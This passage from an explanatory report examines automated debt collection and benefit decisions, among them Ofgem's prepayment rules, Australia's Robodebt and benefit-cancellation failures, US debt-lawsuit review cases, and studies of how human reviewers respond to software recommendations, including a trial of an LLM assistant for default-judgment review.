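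Exactly a year after her death, New Jersey's governor signed Linda's Law. When customers who rely on powered medical equipment to survive fail to pay, the law bars electric utilities from disconnecting them for 90 days (New Jersey Office of the Governor, *Governor Murphy Signs "Linda's Law"*, 2019). Utilities must also ask all residential customers twice a year whether anyone in the home uses such equipment.

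With the twice-yearly question, customers no longer have to know about the protection and ask for it. The question would have given Daniels's family another chance to get her oxygen on record. But she entered hospice care less than three months before she died, and someone can start using oxygen the day after a survey and lose power before the next one. The law protects medical customers for 90 days, while Ofgem's bar on forced prepayment lasts as long as the medical need. Under either rule, a household that never answers can remain unprotected.

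### Who pays for unpaid bills

Suppliers argue that restrictions on collecting debts make energy more expensive for everyone else. British households owed about £5 billion in energy debt and arrears in the second quarter of 2026, three times as much as in 2021. This adds about £67 a year to the average bill, almost double the level before 2022, according to ABC Money's *Ofgem and government expect suppliers to do more* (2026). The TUC's *Energy costs "crushing households"* reports from Ofgem's data that about 1.2 million electricity accounts are in debt with no repayment plan, and that the average electricity debt is £842. That is more than four times the £200 threshold for forced prepayment.

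*Energy Debt Everyone Pays* (2026), by the suppliers' trade body Energy UK, blames a series of regulatory actions for making it easier to get into debt and harder to get out. Forced prepayment limits debt because the household can no longer run up a new unpaid bill. But high prices also increased debt, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate. Nine suppliers had permission to restart forced prepayment by January 2025 (Ofgem, *Check energy suppliers that can install prepayment meters without household permission*), yet total debt rose from £4.4 billion to £5 billion in the year to mid-2026. However, British Gas has not restarted forced fitting under warrant.

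Ofgem estimated in 2023 that its rules would add £4 to £16 a year per household in bad debt, but warned that the figures were very uncertain. Even £16 would be only about half the increase in the cost of debt since before 2022. Ofgem judged that the benefits, including fewer winter deaths in cold homes, would outweigh the cost.

Customers still owe their debts under the rules, and suppliers can still move most households in arrears to prepayment. For households they may not switch, suppliers can use other proportionate methods, such as court claims. This protects the people for whom losing supply is most dangerous and leaves suppliers a way to collect from healthy customers who refuse to pay.

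Prepayment also suits some people whom suppliers force onto it. Ofgem's *New prepayment meter rules extend protections for vulnerable people* describes customer research published with the rules. Some customers said that installation under warrant had intimidated them, but many, including some whose meters were fitted under warrant, said that prepayment gave them control over their budget and ended the stress of unexpectedly high bills. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt, says that many of those affected by the British Gas case went without heat in midwinter because they couldn't afford to top up.

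In October 2026 the government and Ofgem announced a review of forced prepayment, so the rules may soon change. The review is meant to protect the most vulnerable households while letting suppliers tackle debt. The government and Ofgem also plan a debt relief scheme for spring 2027, for people who are unlikely to be able to repay debts they built up during the 2022–24 energy crisis. Up to 2.4 million customers have debts that might qualify, according to Ofgem's *New 'circuit breaker' strategy launched to help households*.

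Another proposal would make remote switching routine when people move home. Suppliers estimate that between £1.1 billion and £1.7 billion of debt comes from accounts in the name of "the occupier", which they use when they don't know who lives at an address. Digital Look's *Ofgem lays plans to wipe 500m of household energy debt* reported that in 2025 Ofgem was considering automatically switching smart meters in these homes to prepayment, with a small amount of credit. A supplier that doesn't know an occupant's name is unlikely to know whether they use an oxygen machine. Citizens Advice Scotland (2026) opposed the plans for home moves because they could leave vulnerable people without power.

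## Robodebt and automatic payment cancellations in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for benefit overpayments that it often could not show had happened, whereas most of the British households that suppliers forced onto prepayment did owe money for energy. The Department of Human Services designed the Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

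### How an average became a debt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. As Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* explains, the Robodebt scheme compared incomes in tax office records with the wages people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. The tax records did not show fortnightly earnings, so the scheme used income averaging, which divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

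Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$700 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. A person with no earnings correctly received A$700. If averaging assigns them imaginary earnings of A$1,000, their calculated entitlement falls by A$425 to A$275. Over 13 fortnights, this creates an apparent overpayment of A$5,525, although the person reported everything accurately. Averaging also understates what they earned while working, but they claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

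People who claimed all year could get false debts too. Under the same rule, the benefit reaches zero once fortnightly earnings reach A$1,550. Someone who earns A$2,000 in half the fortnights and nothing in the rest should receive A$9,100 over the year. Averaging treats them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, which gives a benefit of A$275 a fortnight, or A$7,150 over the year, and so a debt of A$1,950. This happens because earnings above A$1,550 in a fortnight don't reduce the benefit any further, but averaging moves some of them into the fortnights without earnings, where they do reduce it.

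Averaging works when earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on it for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Averaging is especially prone to error for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it from Centrelink would have the same A$26,000 on the tax record as the honest claimant in the example. The annual total is therefore a reason to review a case, but only payslips or bank records can show whether there is a debt.

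### Who had to find the payslips

Staff had previously treated a mismatch as the start of an inquiry and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the total without breaking it down by fortnight, the software could average the tax office's figure and calculate a debt.

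Under Robodebt, employees no longer had to check a person's averaged income against pay records before raising a debt. The person had to prove that the average was wrong, which in 2016 could mean finding payslips from a casual job six years earlier. Someone who had moved, was ill or had thrown the payslips away could end up with the same debt as someone who had hidden income.

Checking by hand would have been expensive. According to the Law Society Journal, the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week by late 2016. If each case took an employee one hour, checking them all would have required more than 500 full-time staff. But the department saved that money partly by passing the work to claimants, who had less access to the records.

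The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and about four in five of its reviews came after that. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in a phase that began in early 2017 and 247,459 in one that began in October 2018. These figures count reviews rather than debts, and one person could face several reviews. In 2020 the government announced refunds for about 470,000 debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

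### Private collectors

The department passed some of the debts to two private collection agencies. A Senate committee chapter published by the Parliament of Australia records that the department measured the programme's performance by its savings. The contract with one of the agencies, Probe Group, included "recovery performance" among its measures. Under either measure, a false debt that someone paid would count as a success.

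Collectors also depended on what Centrelink had recorded. The New Daily (2023) reports that 18 months before the death of a man named Cauzzo, whose case came up at the inquiry, Centrelink had found that he had a permanent psychiatric disorder. Nobody noted this on his file. As with Linda Daniels's oxygen in New Jersey, a protection for vulnerable people could not work if the organisation that knew about the illness didn't record it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

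The government ended its contracts with external debt collectors in April 2023, more than three years after it stopped relying on averages alone.

### The court cases and the compensation

People who challenged their debts sometimes won. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling corrected only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

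In late 2019 the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful because an average alone could not establish that a person owed anything. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it agreed to settle a class action and to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

In June 2021, the court approved the first settlement, which required the government to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this as interest for some members of the class. The payment was in addition to refunds of money that people had already repaid.

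Gordon Legal, the firm behind the class action, appealed against that settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million for the harm the scheme had caused. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government must also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments.

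Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which Gordon Legal expects to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments starting in mid-2028. Anyone who missed the final registration date in May 2026 gets none of the new money. Information Age puts compensation under the two settlements at A$587 million. The lawyers' figure of more than A$2.4 billion also includes refunds.

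### What the Royal Commission recommended

Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, whose *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Holmes found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. The commission also examined the scheme's economic costs and found its projected savings unrealistic.

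Holmes called the removal of the human element from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did". But people inside the government had opportunities to stop the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, quotes Holmes's criticism of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Having more staff check individual debts would have caught many false ones, but it would not have made averaging lawful or forced senior officials to disclose that it was unlawful.

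Two recommendations dealt with automated decisions. Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It would give people a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation, and departments would publish their business rules and algorithms for outside experts to examine. With published rules, a welfare lawyer could have shown that averaging was wrong for every claimant with uneven earnings, without winning one tribunal case after another.

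Holmes also wanted a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the body would examine fairness, bias and ease of use as well as the technology. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

### When "must" became "may"

While Holmes was holding hearings, another Australian benefits system was unlawfully cancelling payments, although this time an official examined each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the software's action came to differ from the official's decision.

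The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises job seekers who repeatedly fail to attend appointments, apply for work or complete other required tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays and cancels the benefits. A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If it decides they can, the person enters the "penalty zone".

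There, a job seeker loses one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. After a third, the job seeker loses the payment for four weeks and must apply again. The four-week loss is A$1,673 at A$836.50 a fortnight, which was near the top of the normal range when the Ombudsman reported.

Before each penalty, an official at Services Australia considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel the payment if the person had no excuse after the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure.

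The notes to the legislation give the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. An official could decide the job seeker had no reasonable excuse and still think four weeks without income was too harsh.

The software had no step for that second question. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse. The officials did not consider the question either, because nobody had changed their procedures. They had the authority to accept or reject an excuse, but in practice they could not reject one and leave the payment in place.

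This continued until DEWR paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman found that they had been unlawful and had affected 964 job seekers. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642, but the last digit appears to be a footnote number. In the Ombudsman's text, a small 2 follows 964, and the timeline repeats the figure without the footnote.

In addition to the 964, 45 people lost payments automatically after the pause began. The software cancelled their payments under a different section of the law because they had not reconnected with employment services within four weeks. DEWR did not pause that type of cancellation until 24 September.

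Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had asked the second question. Nobody can now say how many.

### Why officials did not see it

DEWR wanted the amendment to reflect its existing practice, so it planned no changes to its procedures or software. But the wording parliament passed created a broad discretion.

The department's policy staff knew that the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed that its lawyers knew too. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. They later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

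Services Australia nearly found the problem in April 2021, a year before the change took effect, when its staff asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies discussed the draft on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that DEWR understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view.

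Later checks had the same weakness. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that it tested those rules against the law. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions without legal support, but its staff assumed automatic cancellation was lawful. A reviewer who started from the organisation's own rules would have found nothing wrong, as with Wells Fargo's legal fees.

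A test based on the new wording could have exposed the fault before April 2022. A tester could have invented a job seeker who had no excuse but whose payment should still continue, tried to enter that decision, and found that the software offered no way to do it.

### Ten months of further cancellations

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it. It received a draft of the advice in March 2024, but cancellations continued until a pause in July, which the department did not announce at the time. DEWR staff first briefed the Ombudsman in late November.

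The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations after the first warning, but thought the department had enough information to act once it received the draft. By continuing, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

Pausing the cancellations would have cost the government little. The 964 cancellations took place over about 27 months, an average of 36 a month. If each person lost A$1,673, or four weeks' income, the government would have paid about A$60,000 more in benefits for each month of the pause. This estimate leaves out any effect on whether other job seekers met their obligations, and any longer gap before people's payments resumed. But losing four weeks' income matters much more to someone on benefits than A$60,000 a month does to a national government.

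The same 2022 legislation also required DEWR's head to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and other protections for people using online employment services. The department drafted one but held it back after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would match the government's wider work on automation, and had still not issued it by August 2025. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

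Two errors in the framework's software also kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone too long, and the repairs caused another error that affected 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. Adding a screen for deciding whether to cancel a payment would not have been enough if the software had put the wrong person in the penalty zone.

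Both agencies accepted the Commonwealth Ombudsman's seven recommendations, according to its *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). One recommendation was that they not resume these cancellations until the systems complied with the law.

ACOSS (2025), Australia's main welfare advocacy body, reports that a second investigation, published that December, found the government's compensation plan neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that applied to the department. The Point (2026) reports that the government also announced A$44 million to repair the system, much of it for human decision-makers. ACOSS counted a million payment suspensions in a year. People whose payments are suspended can later be paid in full, but those without savings may miss rent while they wait.

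### An aged-care result that assessors could not change

In the job seekers' case, the law gave officials a choice that the software left out. A similar choice was deliberately removed from Australia's aged-care assessment system, which determines how much help older people receive at home. That system withholds support rather than enforcing debts, but it also raises the question of who can override the usual result.

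An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the person's priority. Both use fixed rules rather than machine learning. Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025), but they lost that power on 1 November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government had decided on the change before its 2024–25 budget.

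An assessor can therefore spend an hour with someone, conclude that the result is clinically wrong and be unable to replace it. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological illness, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026. Those requests show that people were dissatisfied, but they don't measure how often the tool was wrong.

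In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman called the department's administration of the system unreasonable. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the department's defence that funding is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently. The department also cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm.

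The Ombudsman replied that the department had run its trials and consultations on older versions of the tool, under previous legislation. The investigation did not examine the clinical accuracy of the results, so it does not show whether assessors would do better. It found that the department had followed neither of Holmes's recommendations on automation. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

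Limited funding is a fair reason to stop assessors from raising everyone's score, but a weaker reason to forbid all exceptions. The department could let assessors override the result if they give a clinical reason, then compare how often each assessor does so and for whom. The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that decision-makers can replace the result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

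The government has instead announced a review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

### Proposals in the federal parliament

The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' power. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the governing Labor party opposed it. The bill had not passed the lower house by July 2026. In late November, a Senate committee was still calling for legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

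Two proposals would cover federal agencies generally. In July the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September that would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions. It would also bar them, with some exceptions, from automating discretionary judgements. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as before parliament, with no recorded vote. A bill from an independent member is unlikely to pass without government support.

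A government bill on disability insurance would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion. According to iTnews, Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that this would make automated decisions harder to review. If parliament expressly authorises a computer to exercise a discretion, a claimant can no longer win just by showing that no person exercised it.

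### What applies to private landlords and creditors

The 964 job seekers did not have to prove that an official would have spared them. A public agency has only the powers that the law gives it, and if the law requires it to exercise discretion, a decision made without doing so can be unlawful even if the result would have been the same. A private landlord usually has no such duty. If a tenant owes rent and the landlord has followed the legal steps, a court will not normally dismiss the case because the landlord's software never considered leniency. Rules such as Ofgem's can create a similar duty for private companies, but only in the industries they cover.

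Owing money to the government is not always safer than owing it to a landlord. *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024) found lasting gaps in the law on how Australian public agencies collect debts. The government can also take repayments out of a person's later benefits without suing first, whereas a landlord generally has to go to court to recover rent or remove a tenant.

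That requirement protects tenants less than it appears to, because a default judgment can make a false balance enforceable if the tenant doesn't respond. Robodebt similarly turned averaged incomes into debts when people didn't respond. False balances are a particular risk when landlords estimate charges. If a landlord divides a building's water bill equally among its apartments, a tenant who was away for half the year may appear to owe money for water they never used. The landlord should check a meter reading or the lease before treating the estimate as arrears.

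Private companies can repeat DEWR's mistake when they relax a policy. For example, a landlord might tell its managers that they may hold back an eviction filing if the tenant is ill, but its software might still file as soon as a manager confirms that the rent is unpaid. The managers would then have no way to use their discretion. The software needs to prompt managers separately for whether the rent is unpaid and whether to file, and it should do nothing until someone has answered both.

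## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

When a landlord's software displays two separate questions, a manager may do no more than click twice. In October 2011 Ralph Gulko, a New Jersey lawyer, spent four seconds on a lawsuit that software and support staff had prepared against Daniel Bock. Gulko typed "GD", for "good", and the computer added his electronic signature.

### Four seconds on a lawsuit

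Daniel Bock fell behind on a credit card. Midland Funding, a company that buys unpaid debts, acquired the account, put the balance at $8,021.57 and hired the law firm Pressler & Pressler to collect it. *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2014), a federal court ruling, describes how the firm came to sue him for the debt.

Midland sent the firm basic data such as Bock's name, address, balance and recent payments. The firm ran computer checks for debtors who were dead or bankrupt or had no verifiable address. It sent Bock a form letter and waited 35 days. Support staff then checked that the deadline for suing had not passed and that Bock lived in the right county. They merged the data into a one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and put it in Gulko's electronic queue.

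Gulko had the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on the other, along with any warnings from the earlier checks. He usually went through 300 to 400 complaints a day. On the day he approved Bock's, he went through 673 and rejected ten. Even if he had worked eight hours without a break, he would have had only 43 seconds for each.

More time at those two screens would not have helped much, because both showed data that Midland had supplied. Comparing them could reveal a copying mistake but not a false debt. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's agreement with the bank or the document that transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint's first claim was that Midland owned the account. An employee at Wells Fargo who saw only the inflated legal fee would have had much the same problem.

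### What a lawyer's signature implies

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a US federal law, bars debt collectors from using false or misleading statements to collect a debt, such as falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. American courts have used this ban to develop the "meaningful involvement" rule, which requires a lawyer whose name is on a collection document to have taken a real part, as a lawyer, in the decision to send it. The violation is misleading the debtor about the lawyer's role, so a debtor can win even if the debt is genuine.

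McNulty traces the rule to debt collection letters. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection company was sending about a million letters a year for a magazine publisher, each with a copy of a lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the wording and the computer procedure but had not looked at the debtors' files, and an appeals court held that the letters were misleading. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer looked at nearly every account for a few seconds and still lost. A New York court said in 2009 that a lawyer who sues should at least read the credit agreement and the creditor's own file.

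McNulty applied the rule to Bock's lawsuit. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has written or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable enough inquiry to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it. Gulko had done neither. McNulty wrote that "a four-second scan" was not reasonable review, but he did not object to the automation or set a minimum time.

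The firm replied that its staff and computers had already checked the case and that consumer debts were simple. It also questioned whether debt collection law should govern lawsuits, because courts have their own rules against baseless claims and judges can dismiss them. McNulty thought this a serious argument but held that the statute's wording covered lawsuits. In practice, the argument also depends on the debtor responding. Bock did respond, asked for evidence, and settled for $3,000.

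Bock won $1,000 from the law firm, the most the statute allows without proof of a loss. The firm appealed, and Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, sent the case back without deciding whether Gulko's involvement was meaningful. The Supreme Court had just held, in an unrelated case, that a person can sue in federal court over a breach of a statute only if they have suffered a concrete harm. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that deceiving Bock about the lawyer's role was such a harm, and restored the judgment. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, noted that another appeal was possible and that nobody had settled what counts as meaningful involvement.

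Other debtors have failed to show a concrete harm. In March 2026 the same New Jersey court dismissed a case about a letter warning that a debt of $517.14 might grow through interest and charges, though none were added. The court held that the plaintiff's uncertainty about the sum did not give standing to sue, according to Orrick's *Court grants post-settlement motion to dismiss in long-running FDCPA putative class action* (2026). A debtor whose only complaint is that a lawyer barely looked at a letter could lack standing for the same reason.

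A regulator, the CFPB, had more success against the firm than Bock did. In 2016 it found that Pressler & Pressler had filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014, with lawyers sometimes spending less than 30 seconds on a case. The firm and two partners had to pay $1 million, and a debt buyer they worked for had to pay $1.5 million. More usefully for future debtors, the CFPB barred them from suing, or threatening to sue, without first obtaining and reviewing documents showing that each debt was accurate and enforceable.

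### Lawyers who wrote the rules but read no files

Another judge accepted much less than this for demand letters. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm, sent 4.2 million of them between July 2011 and October 2017 without a lawyer first reviewing each account. Nugent (2018) ruled for the firm in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, finding that its lawyers were meaningfully involved because they had vetted the creditors, sampled account documents, written the letters and set the criteria for screening out unsuitable accounts.

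The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, where the lawyer had also approved the letter and the procedure, though Weltman's lawyers did much more. Less was also at stake than in Bock's case, because Weltman did require a lawyer to review an account before suing. The CFPB's expert had surveyed 634 people and found that 40 per cent of those shown the real letter thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20 per cent of those shown a version that said "collection services" instead of "attorneys at law". Nugent did not find the expert credible. The expert had delegated much of the survey but said under questioning that he was "meaningfully involved" in it.

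The CFPB once proposed to define how much lawyer involvement in a debt claim was enough. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2020), it dropped the definition in 2020 after some critics predicted more confusion and consumer advocates called it too lenient. It maintained that the involvement rule itself had a valid basis in the statute. American lawyers therefore still have no agreed minimum number of minutes or documents for reviewing a debt claim.

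### When nobody defends the claim

In a contested case, most of the evidence against a claim comes from the defendant. A tenant can bring receipts, and someone sued over a debt can explain that it belongs to another person with the same name. If the defendant doesn't respond, the court has only the claimant's papers. Whoever reviews the request for a default judgment is then the last check before the claim becomes enforceable, and may be the only person who has opened the documents.

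*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined how staff review requests for default judgment at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Defendants there respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases. Staff review as many as 30,000 requests a year in these cases, and spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

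To find out what the staff missed, Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had given a debt buyer a default judgment. Trained law students assessed each file three times independently, and the majority view on each requirement counted as correct. The court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of cases, for example because the claimant had sued too late. It should have reduced the sum in 10 per cent, and in 32 per cent it should have made the claimant correct the papers before granting judgment. If 4 per cent is typical, the court grants more than a thousand judgments a year that it should refuse.

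Of the cases the researchers sampled at the request stage, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. Judges and staff who approve almost everything are not necessarily careless. Most of the claims were sound, and a reviewer has little chance of finding a defective one in four minutes.

### The Los Angeles experiment

Worledge and colleagues built software called the Default Assistant to help with the search. It covers seven requirements, including that the claimant prove the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, the date of the last payment and the name of every company that has owned the debt since. Nobody at Pressler & Pressler had checked the transfer of Bock's debt.

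For each requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages, and a language model picks out quotations and tables. A program checks that these appear in the file and discards any that don't. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with links to the highlighted passages. A reviewer can check a payment date by opening one page instead of searching all 55. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models had long surpassed by late 2026.

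The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a session they designed with a lawyer on the court's staff. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The analysis compares 204 case reviews from each group.

Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent 12.8 seconds less on each, about a quarter less time. The largest gains came when the answer was somewhere in a long file. Errors about the written-off balance fell by 62 per cent and errors about the last payment by 47 per cent. The students' confidence hardly changed.

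Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether reviewers stop bad claims, because most claims meet most requirements. Results are more mixed for reviews of defective claims.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a claim that should have failed outright | 8 of 11 reviews | 9 of 11 reviews |
| Noticed that the claimant had asked for too much | 11 of 18 reviews | 17 of 18 reviews |
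| Passed a claim that had no fatal defect | 82 per cent | 91 per cent |

Students sometimes reviewed the same case, so even the improvement from 11 to 17 comes from only one or two cases. The evidence that the assistant reduced false alarms is stronger than the evidence that it helped students catch fatal defects. When the ownership history of a debt was defective, each group noticed the defect only half the time.

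The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right. This automation bias lowered accuracy by less than the correct recommendations raised it. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender barely changed the assistant's accuracy.

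The students worked in better conditions than the court's staff, with an explicit checklist and more than twice as much time. Even those without the assistant rejected many more defective claims than the court had. The assistant might therefore help more at the court's usual pace, or it might help less, because experienced staff already know where to look. The experiment also lasted only four hours, and people may check less carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

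They also suggest that a similar tool could help with undefended eviction cases, where staff have to read leases and rent ledgers. The tool would quote the ledger accurately even if the ledger was wrong. In the Greensboro student's case, it would have found the false arrears figure and linked to the page. A claimant's file seldom includes the payment that the claimant lost or the defendant's reason for not replying.

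### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

When someone phones Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score screeners saw was sometimes wrong, though usually not by much.

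In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how child-welfare staff respond to false scores, which it would be unethical to show them on purpose. They recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the software arrived.

Screeners used the scores. They still sent about 45 per cent of reports for investigation, but they chose more of the high-risk ones than before. They did not rely on the scores alone, though. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, against about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, as more than half of the investigations into these underrated reports led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 per cent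 for the other reports in that range.

Screeners were worse at discounting scores that were too high. The software labelled the reports it rated highest-risk "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the label and 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake. In debt collection, the greater risk is this kind of error, in which the software recommends acting against someone it should have left alone.

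Besides seeing the score, the screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the facts that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, and they made the decision themselves in all but the "mandatory" cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of these conditions helped, but they could not vary them to find out which mattered most. They wonder whether staff who start the job with a score already on the screen will learn to read the records as well as these screeners did.

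The software did not show screeners how it had reached a score. If it had, they might have noticed a zero where the records listed several earlier reports and recognised the fault, or the summary might have discouraged them from opening the records. In practice, they overrode many wrong scores, apparently without discovering why the scores were wrong.

### When people trust a machine too much, or too little

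Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, like a pilot who watches for alerts and stops scanning the instruments. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on the machine more. People who expect to answer for their decisions are less prone to automation bias.

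Researchers have also found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a machine make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. Most studies of automation bias involve questions with a knowable answer, such as which part of an aircraft has failed, while most studies of aversion involve predictions, such as how well a student will do. If the same pattern holds in housing, managers may be too ready to believe a ledger that shows a tenant owes $900 and to dismiss a score that predicts the tenant will catch up.

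Asking the software to explain itself doesn't reliably help. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became more likely to accept wrong recommendations when the system explained its reasoning. One of the most recent is reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025). The same research suggests that people rely less on wrong answers when they get evidence they can check, so the Los Angeles assistant links every recommendation to a page.

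Letting reviewers override software also lets them act on their own prejudices. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. They found no comparable pattern in Allegheny County.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

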